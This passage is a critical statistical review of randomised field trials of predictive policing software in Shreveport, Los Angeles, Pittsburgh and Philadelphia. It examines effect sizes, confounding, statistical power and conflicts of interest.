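The forecast districts therefore had 16 fewer crimes each than if crime had fallen by the same number there as in the comparison districts. The standard error of that difference is 53.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 121 fewer crimes to 89 more. Relative to the crime expected in a forecast district, the estimate is a 5% reduction and the interval runs from a 36% fall to a 27% rise, which is consistent with either a very effective forecast or a harmful one.

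RAND also broke the result down by month. In the table, a negative number means that crime fell more in the forecast districts than in the districts paired with them.

| | June | July | Aug. | Sept. | Oct. | Nov. | Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer hours, forecast districts | 1,149 | 1,316 | 1,144 | 410 | 418 | 446 | 351 |
| Difference in crime per district | −6.3 | −8.0 | −14.7 | −22.0 | −2.7 | +17.3 | +20.3 |

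Over the first four months, property crime in districts A and B fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to their pairs. In district C it rose slightly. By November the forecast districts were doing worse than the comparison districts, where commanders were greatly increasing their special operations against Christmas thefts.

RAND warns against reading the early months as the effect of the programme when officers took it seriously. The researchers chose the four-month period partly by looking at the data, and ran 18 tests, some of which would look significant by chance. The gap between the two groups had also been about as large at other times in the previous five years. The largest gap came in September, after hours had fallen by nearly two thirds. The effect of earlier patrols may have lasted into that month, or the new daily maps may have helped, but chance is at least as likely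 an explanation.

### Weak forecast, weak delivery or too few districts

The forecast may have given officers little new information. During RAND's ride-alongs in districts A and B, officers looked at new maps and remarked that they already knew where the hotspots were. They credited their results to focused patrols and better relations with residents, who had started waving at patrol cars. The commander of district C complained that a forecast for a whole month only led to ordinary directed patrols. If the forecast mostly marked the places that the comparison districts were patrolling, the two groups could hardly have had different results. But nobody published how far the two kinds of map overlapped, so the idea that the forecast added little remains a plausible guess.

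The evidence of weak delivery is much stronger. The monthly meetings didn't happen, officers' hours fell sharply and the two commands targeted different crimes. Both commands used the same model but got opposite results in the first four months. If that difference was not chance, it came from the tactics, the hours or the districts themselves. RAND points out that officers could use the approach from districts A and B with an ordinary hotspot map.

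The small number of districts is enough to explain why the result was not statistically significant. RAND calculated that crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to be likely to detect the effect. Extra patrols reduce crime by about 11% on average even when the comparison places get only routine policing, and a better map could add only part of that. There were also only 12 possible random assignments, because two of four districts were drawn in one block and one of two in the other. Even if the actual assignment had given the best result of all 12 for the forecast, that would happen by chance one time in 12, or about 8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

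CEBCP rates the Shreveport study as rigorous and lists its outcome as "No evidence of an effect". That is accurate, but it isn't evidence that forecasts have no effect, because the trial could not have detected an effect of the size a forecast might realistically have.

### What the forecasts cost

RAND estimated that the forecast districts spent $13,000 to $20,000 (6% to 10%) less on special operations than the comparison districts. Its best estimates were about $193,000 for the forecast districts and $211,000 for the comparison districts. Since crime did not differ detectably, this could look like the same result for less money.

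The forecasts didn't produce the saving, though. They added about $17,000 in extra work by analysts and records staff. The forecast districts cost less because they ran short of officers, so their officers worked 5,233 hours, compared with 5,999 in the comparison districts. About $10,000 of the saving also depends on an assumption about pay. The department had not recorded the ranks of the officers in the comparison districts, so RAND estimated their pay at $33.75 an hour, compared with $32.04 in the forecast districts.

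The cost figures leave out the licence fee that a force buying a commercial product would have to pay, because the department already owned the statistics and mapping software. Making the maps by hand took so much work that RAND judged the whole effort unsustainable beyond about six months.

### A better version of the trial

RAND recommends that future trials use the same tactics and the same effort in both groups, so that only the choice of map differs. NIJ, which funded the trial, adds in its summary, *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, that this would also increase a trial's statistical power. The Shreveport department would have needed someone with authority over all the commanders involved, since its analysts could choose the cells but could not tell a district how to patrol them.

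RAND also suggests comparing the forecast with a hotspot map to see how much they differ in practice. A force can do this before paying for overtime by drawing both maps for past months and counting the cells that appear on only one. If there are few, officers will patrol nearly the same blocks with either map, and even a large trial is unlikely to find a difference.

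## The Los Angeles field trial

Supporters of crime forecasting most often cite a Los Angeles trial in which Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using their aftershock model reduced crime by 7.4%. The trial ran from November 2011 to January 2013, overlapping with the one in Shreveport. It had a stronger design because the same officers used both kinds of map, under the same instructions, on 510 randomly assigned days.

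### Random days instead of random districts

In each of three police divisions, the algorithm and a crime analyst each produced a separate map with 20 boxes for every 12-hour shift, except in Foothill, where one map covered the whole 24 hours. Once both maps were final, a random number generator picked the one that officers would get for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike except for where the boxes were, and neither officers nor commanders knew whether the algorithm or the analyst had made theirs.

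| Division | Period | Algorithm days | Analyst days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | November 2011 to April 2012 | 62 | 62 |
| North Hollywood | March to September 2012 | 70 | 82 |
| Southwest | May 2012 to January 2013 | 117 | 117 |

The researchers dropped another 68 days, 48 of them in Foothill, because the analyst was away.

This design compares each division with itself, so the officers, streets and crime problems are the same on treatment and control days. The Shreveport trial instead compared three districts with three others. In both trials, the crime counts cover whole divisions or districts, not only the flagged boxes.

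Commanders told officers to use their spare time to "get in the box" and left the tactics to them. The two kinds of day were meant to differ only in where the boxes were. The secrecy may not have been perfect, because an attentive officer could have noticed that the algorithm's boxes hardly moved from one week to the next, while the analysts' boxes moved constantly.

### Where the 7.4% comes from

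Officers used their in-car computers to log when they entered and left each box. The average visit lasted 20 minutes. Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes and 552 in the analysts', a difference that could be due to chance. Time in the boxes varied a lot from day to day, with a standard deviation of 430 minutes on algorithm days.

The researchers used this variation to estimate the effect of patrol. They fitted a straight line to the daily figures, separately for each kind of day:

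$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in division *j* on day *i*, and $X_{ij}$ is the number of minutes that officers spent in that day's boxes. $\mu_j$ is the expected number of crimes in the division on a day when officers spend no time in the boxes, $\beta$ is the change in crime for each extra minute, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error.

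| | Slope β (crimes per minute) | Standard error | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm days | −0.00098 | 0.00043 | 0.02 |
| Analyst days | −0.00047 | 0.00051 | 0.36 |
| All days together | −0.00075 | 0.00033 | 0.02 |

On algorithm days, 1,000 more minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average patrol time, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, which is 7.4% of the regression estimate of 58.17 crimes without any such patrol. The 95% confidence interval for this percentage is about 1% to 14%.

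So the 7.4% figure comes from comparing an average algorithm day with a hypothetical day on which no officer logged any time in a box, not from comparing the algorithm with the analysts. The corresponding figure for the analysts' maps is a 3.5% fall, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 4% rise.

### Why quiet days could produce the same slope

The researchers randomly assigned maps to days, but not the number of minutes officers patrolled. Officers went to the boxes when they had time, and they had less time on days with more calls. Days with many burglaries probably have more calls, so crime would be lower on days with more patrol in the boxes even if the patrols deterred nobody.

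Mohler and colleagues provide evidence that calls determined how much time officers had for stops. The lengths of the stops follow an exponential distribution, as expected if a new call can end a stop at any moment. Mohler and colleagues interpret the pattern this way too, but their regression does not include the number of calls.

It is possible to estimate how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose that each additional crime takes *c* minutes away from the boxes and that patrols have no effect on crime. The slope would then be −*c* times the variance of daily crime, divided by the variance of patrol minutes. If crimes occur independently at about eight a day, their variance is also about eight, so

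$$\beta \approx -c \times \frac{8}{430^2}$$

This equals −0.00098 when *c* is about 23 minutes. Taking a burglary report could easily keep a car busy for that long, but officers would not otherwise have spent all of that time in a box, and some victims report a theft a day or more later. Other emergency calls probably matter more, since they also keep officers busy and may be more common on days with more burglaries. A modest effect of this kind could therefore account for the whole slope, though this doesn't prove that the slope is spurious.

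Two other features of the data could have the same effect. Patrol time rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, and the regression has no term for the date, so its estimate of the patrol effect would include any unrelated fall in crime over those months. Officers also logged their own patrol times, and the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* warned that forgotten logouts could inflate such figures. A forgotten logout probably lasts longer on a quiet day, when no call comes in to interrupt it. Purely random logging errors would instead make the slope look flatter than it is.

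The best reply to this objection is that busy days should distort both slopes equally, since the same officers answered the same kinds of calls whichever map they had. Yet the algorithm's slope is twice as steep. If the distortion is the same, subtracting one slope from the other removes it and leaves the algorithm's advantage per minute of patrol:

$$0.00098 - 0.00047 = 0.00051, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{0.00043^2 + 0.00051^2} \approx 0.00067$$

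The two slopes differ by only about 0.8 standard errors. If the two maps were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 44% of the time. Only one of the slopes is statistically significant, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant.

### Algorithm days against analyst days

A simpler test compares the number of crimes on days with each type of map, without using patrol minutes. The test is fair because a random draw assigned the maps to days. Mohler and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their tables contain the totals.

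| | Crimes on algorithm days | Per day | Crimes on analyst days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 | 5.6 | 347 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 611 | 8.7 | 732 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 981 | 8.4 | 936 | 8.0 |
| All three | 1,938 | 7.8 | 2,015 | 7.7 |

Divisions had about 7.8 crimes a day when officers used the algorithm's map and 7.7 when they used the analyst's.

These totals are approximate because they cover only shifts with exactly 20 boxes. The Southwest analyst sometimes drew fewer, so the analyst total for Southwest is too low. The silent test can correct this because it scored the algorithm's unused boxes on the same 117 analyst days, and the algorithm always drew 20. The total for those days was 986 crimes. With that figure, Southwest averaged 8.4 crimes a day on both analyst and algorithm days, and the overall average for analyst days rises to 7.9.

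In the corrected totals, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days after adjusting for the different mix of days in each division. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% less crime to 5% more. The trial therefore can't rule out the advantage of about 4% that the two slopes imply. A trial would need about 2,500 days, five times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

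The algorithm's slope can be twice as steep as the analysts' while the daily totals hardly differ because its regression line starts higher. With no patrol, the choice of map can't affect crime, so the two lines should start at the same level apart from chance. Instead, the algorithm's line starts at an average of 8.4 crimes a day across the divisions, and the analysts' at 8.2. At the average patrol time, the lines have fallen to 7.8 and 7.9. More than half of the algorithm's apparent advantage therefore only makes up for its higher starting point.

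### Crime outside the boxes

On algorithm days, 81 of 1,938 crimes (4.2%) happened in the boxes. A 7.4% reduction across a whole division is larger than that share, so most of the prevented crimes would have to come from outside the boxes.

In Southwest, the only one of the three divisions with a silent test, the algorithm's boxes had eight fewer crimes over 117 days with the extra patrols than without them, or about 0.07 fewer a day. The regression implies about 0.6 fewer crimes a day overall. If both figures are right, patrols prevented roughly eight crimes elsewhere for each one they prevented in a box.

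Mohler and colleagues explain how patrols could deter crime outside the boxes they cover. An offender who stays at home after seeing an officer commits no crime anywhere. If that offender comes out a few hours later and sees an officer again, in the same box or a nearby one, the deterrent effect "may last well beyond those particular policing events".

This is plausible, and trials of hotspot patrol have often found less crime in nearby streets, but the spillover would have to be very large to account for the rest of the 7.4%. If each of a box's eight neighbours has half as much crime as the box, crime in the neighbours would have to fall by about 35%, twice the 17% fall in the boxes themselves. The algorithm's boxes in Southwest were also densely clustered, so they had fewer separate neighbours than this assumes. Busy days seem a simpler explanation for most of the 7.4%.

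Officers might also have prevented crime across a wide area by arresting prolific offenders. There is little evidence for this, because total arrests in the divisions did not rise on algorithm days.

### Twice the crime prevented?

In 2018 Brantingham and colleagues wrote that the Los Angeles experiments provided evidence that the algorithm could "double the amount of crime prevented". That claim comes from dividing the algorithm's 7.4% reduction in crime by the analysts' 3.5%. Two pages later, they correctly acknowledge that the standard errors are too large to conclude that the algorithm's reduction was greater. The same regression is consistent with anything from 14% less crime with the algorithm than with the analysts' maps to 6% more.

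The original paper also presents the doubling as confirmation of the silent tests, in which the algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. The match is weak support, because the two slopes are so uncertain that their ratio could easily have been one or five.

The projected savings have the same problem. Mohler and colleagues estimate that, compared with no patrol, the algorithm would save Los Angeles about $17.3 million a year and the analysts' maps about $8.2 million. The difference of $9 million, which matters to a department choosing between the two kinds of map, isn't statistically distinguishable from zero in the trial. The estimates are conservative in that they count only police and court spending, about $3,700 per crime on average, and leave out victims' losses. But they don't subtract the cost of patrol time, which would be about 79,000 hours a year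 across the city.

### Carry-over between days

Because the map could change every day, a patrol guided by one map might affect crime on the next day, when the other map was in use. Mohler and colleagues assumed that the days were independent, citing evidence that a patrol's effect lasts about two hours. They also pointed out that algorithm days and analyst days were equally likely to follow either kind of day.

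If Monday's patrols still deter some burglars on Tuesday, the random order makes that benefit as likely to fall on an analyst day as on an algorithm day, so it doesn't favour either. However, the comparison misses the part of the effect that arrives a day late. If the next day's effect were half as strong as the same-day effect, using the algorithm every day would prevent 1.5 times as much crime as the trial measured. If burglars instead waited a day, using it every day would prevent less than the trial measured.

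This assumption is in some tension with the explanation for crime outside the boxes. Independent days require the effect of a patrol to fade quickly, while a 7.4% reduction requires offenders to stay away long enough to affect crime across the division. Both could be true if deterrence lasts several hours and no longer, which is a narrow range. Mohler and colleagues suggest that future trials could leave buffer days between the two methods or switch by the week, though such trials would have to run longer.

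### The authors' stake in PredPol

According to the note on the published paper, PredPol's co-founders Mohler and Brantingham and three of their co-authors held stock in the company. An earlier version of the paper listed those three co-authors as members of the company's board of advisers. The other two of the seven authors worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, whose officers and analysts took part in the study.

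This is not evidence that the results are false. The authors disclosed their interests, chose the map at random and published enough detail for others to check their conclusions, including the figures used in all the recalculations above. The silent tests are also hard to bias, because the algorithm and the analysts had to select their boxes before the crimes occurred.

A financial interest matters more where researchers have choices to make. The paper could have led with the comparison between days, which shows almost no difference, but it led with the slope on patrol minutes, which was statistically significant. It doesn't mention an analysis plan written in advance, so readers can't tell whether the regression was the original plan. Researchers without a stake in a product make similar choices, because significant results are easier to publish. It is sensible to give the most weight to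 the randomised comparison and to ask someone else to repeat the regression with emergency calls and dates included, which would need only the daily figures.

### Arrests and ethnicity

In a follow-up, Brantingham and colleagues used the same randomized days to test whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. They counted arrests for any offence, both in the boxes and across the whole division. The figures for North Hollywood's algorithm days are scaled up from 70 days to 82.

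| Arrests | In boxes, analyst days | In boxes, algorithm days | Whole division, analyst days | Whole division, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 1,016 | 1,092 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 1,614 | 1,531 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 2,840 | 2,702 |

Total arrests in the boxes roughly doubled, but arrests across the divisions did not change significantly. The algorithm seems to have changed where officers made arrests more than how many they made.

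The researchers found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of the people arrested, either in the boxes or across the divisions, but the test in the boxes could easily have missed a moderate difference. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Because the numbers are small, the true share in the algorithm's boxes could be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 17 points higher than in the analysts'. Even if the mix is the same, more arrests can place a larger burden on the people who live near the boxes. In Southwest, 71 Black people were arrested in the analysts' boxes and 158 in the algorithm's.

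Brantingham and colleagues argue that the extra arrests reflect the extra crime in the algorithm's boxes, because the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower. However, it is hard to understand why they list 1,937 crimes in Southwest's algorithm boxes. The city records about 180,000 crimes a year, so an average division would have about 2,700 in 117 days, and 20 boxes could not plausibly contain 70% of them. The counts may cover a longer period, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

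Their conclusion still holds with the original trial's counts in place of these. Burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles were about 1.9 times as common per day in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', and arrests were about twice as common. But arrest counts leave out stops and searches that don't lead to an arrest. The researchers had no data on these, although they think it unlikely that stops rose while arrests stayed level.

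### How others have rated the trial

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of crime programmes, rates the software "Promising" and lists the programme as no longer active. The 7.4% reduction is for average patrol time, about 620 minutes a day, compared with no patrol in the boxes. The CrimeSolutions summary describes it as statistically significant, but wrongly presents it as a reduction per thousand minutes of patrol, compared with patrols using the analysts' predictions.

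CEBCP classifies the study as "Very Rigorous" and "Effective". The random assignment of days supports the "Very Rigorous" rating, but the "Effective" rating relies on patrol minutes, which were not randomly assigned. The R Street Institute notes the authors' financial interest and says it tempers the result, but it also credits the software with reducing crime in Kent. Officers in Kent never received the forecasts, so the trial there could not have reduced crime.

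These ratings are more favourable than the National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018), published three years after the Los Angeles paper. That report found too little rigorous research to judge crime prediction software. At a later workshop, described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a speaker still recommended randomised trials to validate place-based models.

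### A related trial in Pittsburgh

No independent team appears to have repeated the Los Angeles trial with the same algorithm. The most similar study, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020), reports a year-long trial in Pittsburgh that used the researchers' own forecasts and targeted homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

The researchers split each of the city's six police zones into two halves with similar amounts of violent crime. They randomly chose which half would get extra patrols first, then swapped the halves every week. Each week the police received 36 hotspots, each 500 feet across, and officers spent an average of 35.5 minutes a day in each one. The researchers also forecast hotspots in the other halves but withheld these forecasts from the police, so they could compare predicted hotspots with and without the patrols.

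The patrolled hotspots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes over the year, a 25.3% reduction, which implies 71 crimes compared with 95. These totals alone are not quite conclusive, since chance would produce a gap that large about 6% or 7% of the time. In a regression on the number of patrols, the effect was clearly significant. As in Los Angeles, the number of patrols was not randomized. But Fitzpatrick and colleagues checked whether officers favoured or avoided the more violent cells, and found no correlation between the patrols a cell received and its crime in weeks without patrols.

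This effect is more plausible in size than the one in Los Angeles. The hotspots covered 0.5% of the city, and 24 crimes were about 1.6% of its 1,461 serious violent crimes that year. Crime was 8.6% lower in cells next to patrolled hotspots, but that result was only weakly significant.

The trial is better evidence about patrol than about forecasting software, because the comparison hotspots got ordinary policing. Half of the hotspots came from a simple 12-month average of past crime, which was the most accurate of ten methods for finding long-standing hotspots. The other half came from a neural network used to find temporary flare-ups. Based on the published percentages, about 19 of the 24 prevented crimes were in hotspots chosen by the average and about five were in those chosen by the network. The network's hotspots had a larger percentage reduction, 33.3% compared with 23.8%, but they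 had only about 15 crimes to prevent.

Foot patrols significantly reduced violent crime in both kinds of hotspot, while car patrols had no detectable effect in either.

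## The Philadelphia trial and the problem of rare events

Fitzpatrick and colleagues found a difference between foot and car patrols, which suggests that what officers do in a cell may matter as much as which cell they go to. A larger trial in Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016 compared three ways of policing areas chosen by the same kind of forecast. One of them looked promising, but the areas had so little crime that the trial was unlikely to show whether it worked.

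### Three ways to police a forecast

Philadelphia has 22 police districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues left out the airport and the district with the least crime, then sorted the other 20 into five blocks of four with similar crime, income and racial mix. Within each block, a random draw gave one district to each of four conditions:

- **Control.** Police carried on as usual and could not log in to the forecasting software.
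- **Awareness.** Officers heard at roll call where the forecast cells were and went there if they had time.
- **Marked car.** Officers got the same briefing, and one marked car, usually with two officers in uniform, spent the shift on the forecast cells.
- **Unmarked car.** This was the same, except that the officers used an unmarked car and often wore plain clothes.

The property phase began on 1 June 2015 and ran for 90 days, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The violence phase began on 1 November and ran for 92 days, from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m., after a new random draw of the districts.

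HunchLab picked three 500-foot cells in each district for each shift. The researchers restricted it in two ways that made it less accurate. It had to pick the same number of cells in quiet districts as in busy ones, and it shuffled its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained that going to the same place every day was boring.

Officers could not stay inside the cells because each cell is about one city block and many streets are one-way, so a car had to drive around the neighbouring blocks to get back. The researchers therefore counted crime in a "treatment area" of the three cells and every cell touching them, about 20 in all.

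Unlike the Los Angeles team, these researchers had no financial stake in the software. One of them, Kevin Bethel, was the deputy police commissioner in charge of patrol.

### What the forecasts caught

Officers in the control districts never saw the forecasts, so those districts provided a silent test:

| Control district | Days with a property crime during the shift (of 90) | Property crimes | Crimes in the treatment area | Treatment area's share of the district |
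|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 127 | 11 (9%) | 5.1% |
| B | 46 | 64 | 12 (19%) | 6.1% |
| C | 74 | 157 | 22 (14%) | 5.7% |
| D | 59 | 92 | 15 (16%) | 12.9% |
| E | 34 | 49 | 8 (16%) | 2.6% |
| All | 274 of 450 | 489 | 68 (14%) | 6.8% |

The treatment areas covered 7% of the total area and had 14% of the crime, a PAI of about 2. On about 40% of district-days, no property crime occurred anywhere in the district during the shift, so no forecast could have been right. Violent crime occurred on only 30% of district-days, and the treatment areas had 24 violent crimes in three months.

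Ratcliffe and colleagues also report scores for the three cells alone. The mean PAI in the five districts ranged from 8 to 25, and the mean PEI from 0.18 to 0.33. These figures seem too high. *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe's follow-up paper on the trial's statistics, reports that the three cells had a property crime on 15 of 450 control district-days (3.3%). At most 15 of the 274 days with a crime could then have had a PEI above zero, so the average could not have exceeded 0.055.

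Dividing the crimes in the whole treatment area by the days with a crime gives figures close to the published PEI averages, such as 11/61 = 0.18 in district A and 8/34 = 0.24 in district E. The researchers may have credited the three cells with crimes from the roughly 17 cells around them. If so, the PAI figures are also too high. Fifteen crimes would be about 3% of the total in about 1% of the area, for a PAI of about 3.

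### Marked cars and a wide interval

The table compares each kind of patrol with the control districts. A rate ratio of 0.69 means 31% fewer crimes. The last column compares the odds that a treatment area had any violent crime in a given week.

| | Property crimes, rate ratio (95% interval) | Violent crimes, rate ratio | Any violent crime in a week, odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 1.11 (0.43 to 2.75) | 1.56 | 1.62 (0.52 to 5.48) |
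| Unmarked car | 1.13 (0.43 to 2.84) | 1.04 | 0.95 (0.28 to 3.12) |
| Marked car | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) | 1.24 | 1.40 (0.43 to 4.52) |

Marked cars were the only tactic with noticeably less property crime, but the interval runs from 73% less crime to 78% more. The paper reports a two-tailed p-value of 0.21, but the estimate is 0.78 standard errors from zero, so 0.21 fits a one-tailed test and the two-tailed value would be a little over 0.4. Because the model is Bayesian, the 0.21 is best read as the probability that marked cars did not reduce crime.

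The trial was meant to show which tactic works best, but it doesn't settle that either, because the estimates for marked and unmarked cars are only about one standard error apart.

Property crime in the marked-car areas was also 40% less likely in the eight hours after the shift, with a p-value of 0.07. Ratcliffe and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that spread to later hours. Some of the drop may instead reflect burglaries prevented during the shift, because the researchers had to date crimes by when someone reported them. A burglary committed at 2 p.m. but discovered and reported at 6 p.m. counted as an evening crime, so preventing it could lower the evening figures.

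Violent crime was higher in the awareness and marked-car districts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratcliffe and colleagues know of no theory that would explain an increase. With so few crimes, chance is the obvious explanation.

The possible benefit for property crime is small in absolute terms. On his web page *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, Ratcliffe puts it at three crimes per district over three months. He estimates that if 21 districts each kept a marked car on three cells for one shift a day, the city would have 256 fewer serious property crimes a year, about 0.5% of its total. This would take about 61,000 car-hours, or 240 for each crime prevented. The police department paid nothing extra during the trial because it took the cars from other duties, but those cars were then not answering calls.

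CrimeSolutions rates the Philadelphia programme "Ineffective", though "Inconclusive" would be a fairer label. Its summary describes a statistically significant 46% fall in property crime with marked cars and significant rises in violence with marked cars and awareness. Ratcliffe and colleagues found none of these differences significant. Their paper gives the 46% as an estimate for the eight hours after the shift, so whoever wrote the summary probably confused that period with the shift itself.

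### All three tactics used the same forecast

No district in the trial sent officers to cells chosen by another method. Even if marked cars did prevent crime, police might have chosen equally good places for them from a map of last year's burglaries. The trial therefore tests tactics, not the forecast. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they assumed that the software did better than chance and asked what police should do with it.

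A 31% reduction would be larger than the 23% in the city's 2009 foot patrol trial, which used ordinary hotspots. Nobody knows how much of the 31%, if it is real, came from the software.

To support the idea that visible patrol deters crime, Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Summers and Rossmo. Over 130 offenders considered a scenario in which two police cars drove past within a short time. About 23% said they would give up for the day, but 63% said they would offend at another time or place. If they did as they said, most of the deterred crime would move. The Philadelphia trial would have detected crime that moved to an adjoining cell or into the next eight hours, but not crime that moved half a mile away.

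### What officers did and thought

Researchers rode in the back of marked and unmarked cars on 101 shifts, about one in 18 car shifts. The cars had no location tracking, so these rides are the best measure of how much time the cars spent in the forecast areas. For about three and a half hours of the eight-hour property shift, at least half of the observed cars were in those areas. The rest of the time, officers were more often at the station, on a break, driving elsewhere or dealing with incidents. Sometimes a car broke down, or its crew made an arrest and nobody could replace them.

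Some officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars, which were of familiar makes and kept circling the same few blocks. If so, the unmarked cars would have been marked in effect, making it harder to compare the two.

In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher report that many officers told observers they thought the task was impossible. "No computer algorithm can interpret real life," one said. Two others said that they had been sent to roughly the same cells night after night without any violent crime there, and that the cells had not moved after a homicide a block away. Another complained that a cell had dropped off the map within two days and that a homicide then happened there. The deliberate shuffling may have caused some such disappearances, but officers had no way of knowing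 that.

The same department readily accepted its ordinary crime maps. One supervisor invited the researchers to look at them "to see where crime really happens", although HunchLab used the same crime records. Officers using a map of past crime can still choose where to go, but they lose that choice when their car is assigned to a forecast area.

The strongest resentment was about the rule that officers in the dedicated cars weren't supposed to take calls outside their cells, even when they heard colleagues struggling with a long queue. They could help an officer who asked for backup, but early in the trial many didn't know that. One officer pointed out that ten jobs were waiting and asked whether anyone really expected officers to patrol the grid.

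Some officers liked the assignment. One who had worked in her district for years found streets she had never patrolled. Others used the quiet hours to talk to residents and pick up information. One evening, two officers told a woman begging outside a shop to move on and later, in a quieter cell, told children playing in a dark street to go home. These contacts may be useful, but they are also extra policing of people who happen to live in a forecast cell.

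Ratcliffe and colleagues know of no case in which officers came across a crime of the predicted type in progress. One would expect this, since there were 68 property crimes in 450 control shifts, each of which covered 20 cells for eight hours.

### How many crimes a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For crime counts, a rough calculation needs only *n*, the number of crimes expected in the control areas, and *d*, the share of crime that patrols prevent.

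The treated areas should have *nd* fewer crimes than the control areas. Counts of independent events have a variance equal to their average, so the variance of the difference is *n* + *n*(1 − *d*). For 80% power in a two-tailed test at the 5% level, the expected difference has to be 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power):

$$nd = 2.8\sqrt{n + n(1-d)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{7.85\,(2-d)}{d^2}$$

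The control areas had 68 property crimes in 90 days. The table shows how many crimes they would have needed and how long the trial would have taken at that rate.

| Real reduction in crime | Crimes needed in the control areas | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 138 | 6 months |
| 20% | 353 | 15 months |
| 11% | 1,230 | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 1,490 | 5.4 years |
| 5% | 6,120 | 22 years |

The 11% row shows the average reduction in crime in randomised trials of hotspot patrol. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of crimes required to detect it, so a trial twice as long as needed for a 31% effect would still be far too short for the average effect of 11%.

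These numbers are too optimistic for the Philadelphia design, because they leave out the differences between districts. Some districts simply have much more crime than others. In the researchers' model, the logarithm of a district's crime rate has a variance of 0.46, so a district one standard deviation above the average has about twice the average crime. With only five districts per condition, a lucky draw can make a tactic look good. The two sources of uncertainty add up:

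$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \underbrace{\frac{2 \times 0.46}{5}}_{\text{districts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{68} + \frac{1}{47}}_{\text{chance in the counts}} \approx 0.184 + 0.036 = 0.220$$

Here 47 is the number of crimes expected in the marked-car areas after a 31% reduction. The square root of the variance is 0.47, which matches the standard error Ratcliffe and colleagues report. More than 80% of the variance comes from the districts.

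A longer trial reduces only the smaller part of the variance. If the trial had run indefinitely with the same ten districts, the standard error would still have been 0.43, and a 31% reduction would have been less than one standard error. Detecting that reduction with this design would take about 64 districts per condition. In the trial as it ran, crime in the marked-car areas would have had to be about 60% lower for the difference to be statistically significant.

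### Taylor and Ratcliffe's alternative trials

Taylor and Ratcliffe studied the same problem by considering how changes to the trial would have affected its results. They began with the three forecast cells alone, where a property crime occurred on 15 control district-days and six marked-car district-days, a 60% reduction. They calculated the power to detect this reduction in a one-tailed test, first with a standard formula based on average rates and then with 1,000 simulated trials using the real daily data from the control and awareness districts.

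| Design | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As conducted | 14% | 25% |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 14% | 24% |
| 15 marked-car districts and 5 control | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts, half with marked cars | 32% | 63% |
| Forecast areas 5 times as large | 36% | over 99% |
| Forecast areas 10 times as large | 63% | over 99% |
| Forecast areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

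The paper's title refers to the second design. The property phase could not continue because the police needed their officers for Pope Francis's visit to Philadelphia in September 2015. Another 90 days would have made almost no difference.

Taylor and Ratcliffe conclude that researchers need much larger forecast areas. Their calculation assumes that crime rises in proportion to the area and that one car remains just as effective. They acknowledge that both assumptions are generous, and they tested weaker effects. With areas five times as large, the simulation had an 84% chance of detecting even a 35% reduction.

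The simulated figures are probably much too high. To create larger areas, the researchers picked district-days without a crime at random and changed them to days with one. This spreads the extra crime evenly over all districts, whereas a busy district would gain more than a quiet one. The simulation therefore shrinks the differences between districts relative to the effect, and those differences are the main obstacle to detecting it. The original analysis supports this concern, since its treatment areas were already about seven times as large as the three cells and the interval still ran from 0.27 to 1.78.

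The 60% starting point is also uncertain because it comes from comparing 15 days with six. If the real effect is closer to the usual 11%, every figure in the table is too high.

Taylor and Ratcliffe also looked for an effect on whole districts. For each group of districts, they plotted weekly property crime from early 2014 to mid-2016 and drew a smooth long-run trend with a 95% confidence band, along with a local average that follows shorter movements. The local average fell below the band during the trial only in the marked-car districts, and it did so at all five levels of smoothing they tried. Ratcliffe reports on his web page that these districts had 3% to 8% less property crime than the control districts.

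They call this a graphical exploration, not a definitive result, and there are good reasons for caution. The local average began to fall before the patrols started, which they attribute partly to the smoothing. The band shows the uncertainty in the long-run trend, not how far crime normally strays from it over a few months. An average district has about 550 serious property crimes in 90 days, so a reduction of 3% to 8% would be roughly 17 to 44 crimes, compared with three in the treatment area. As in Los Angeles, nearly all of the benefit would have to come from outside the patrolled areas.

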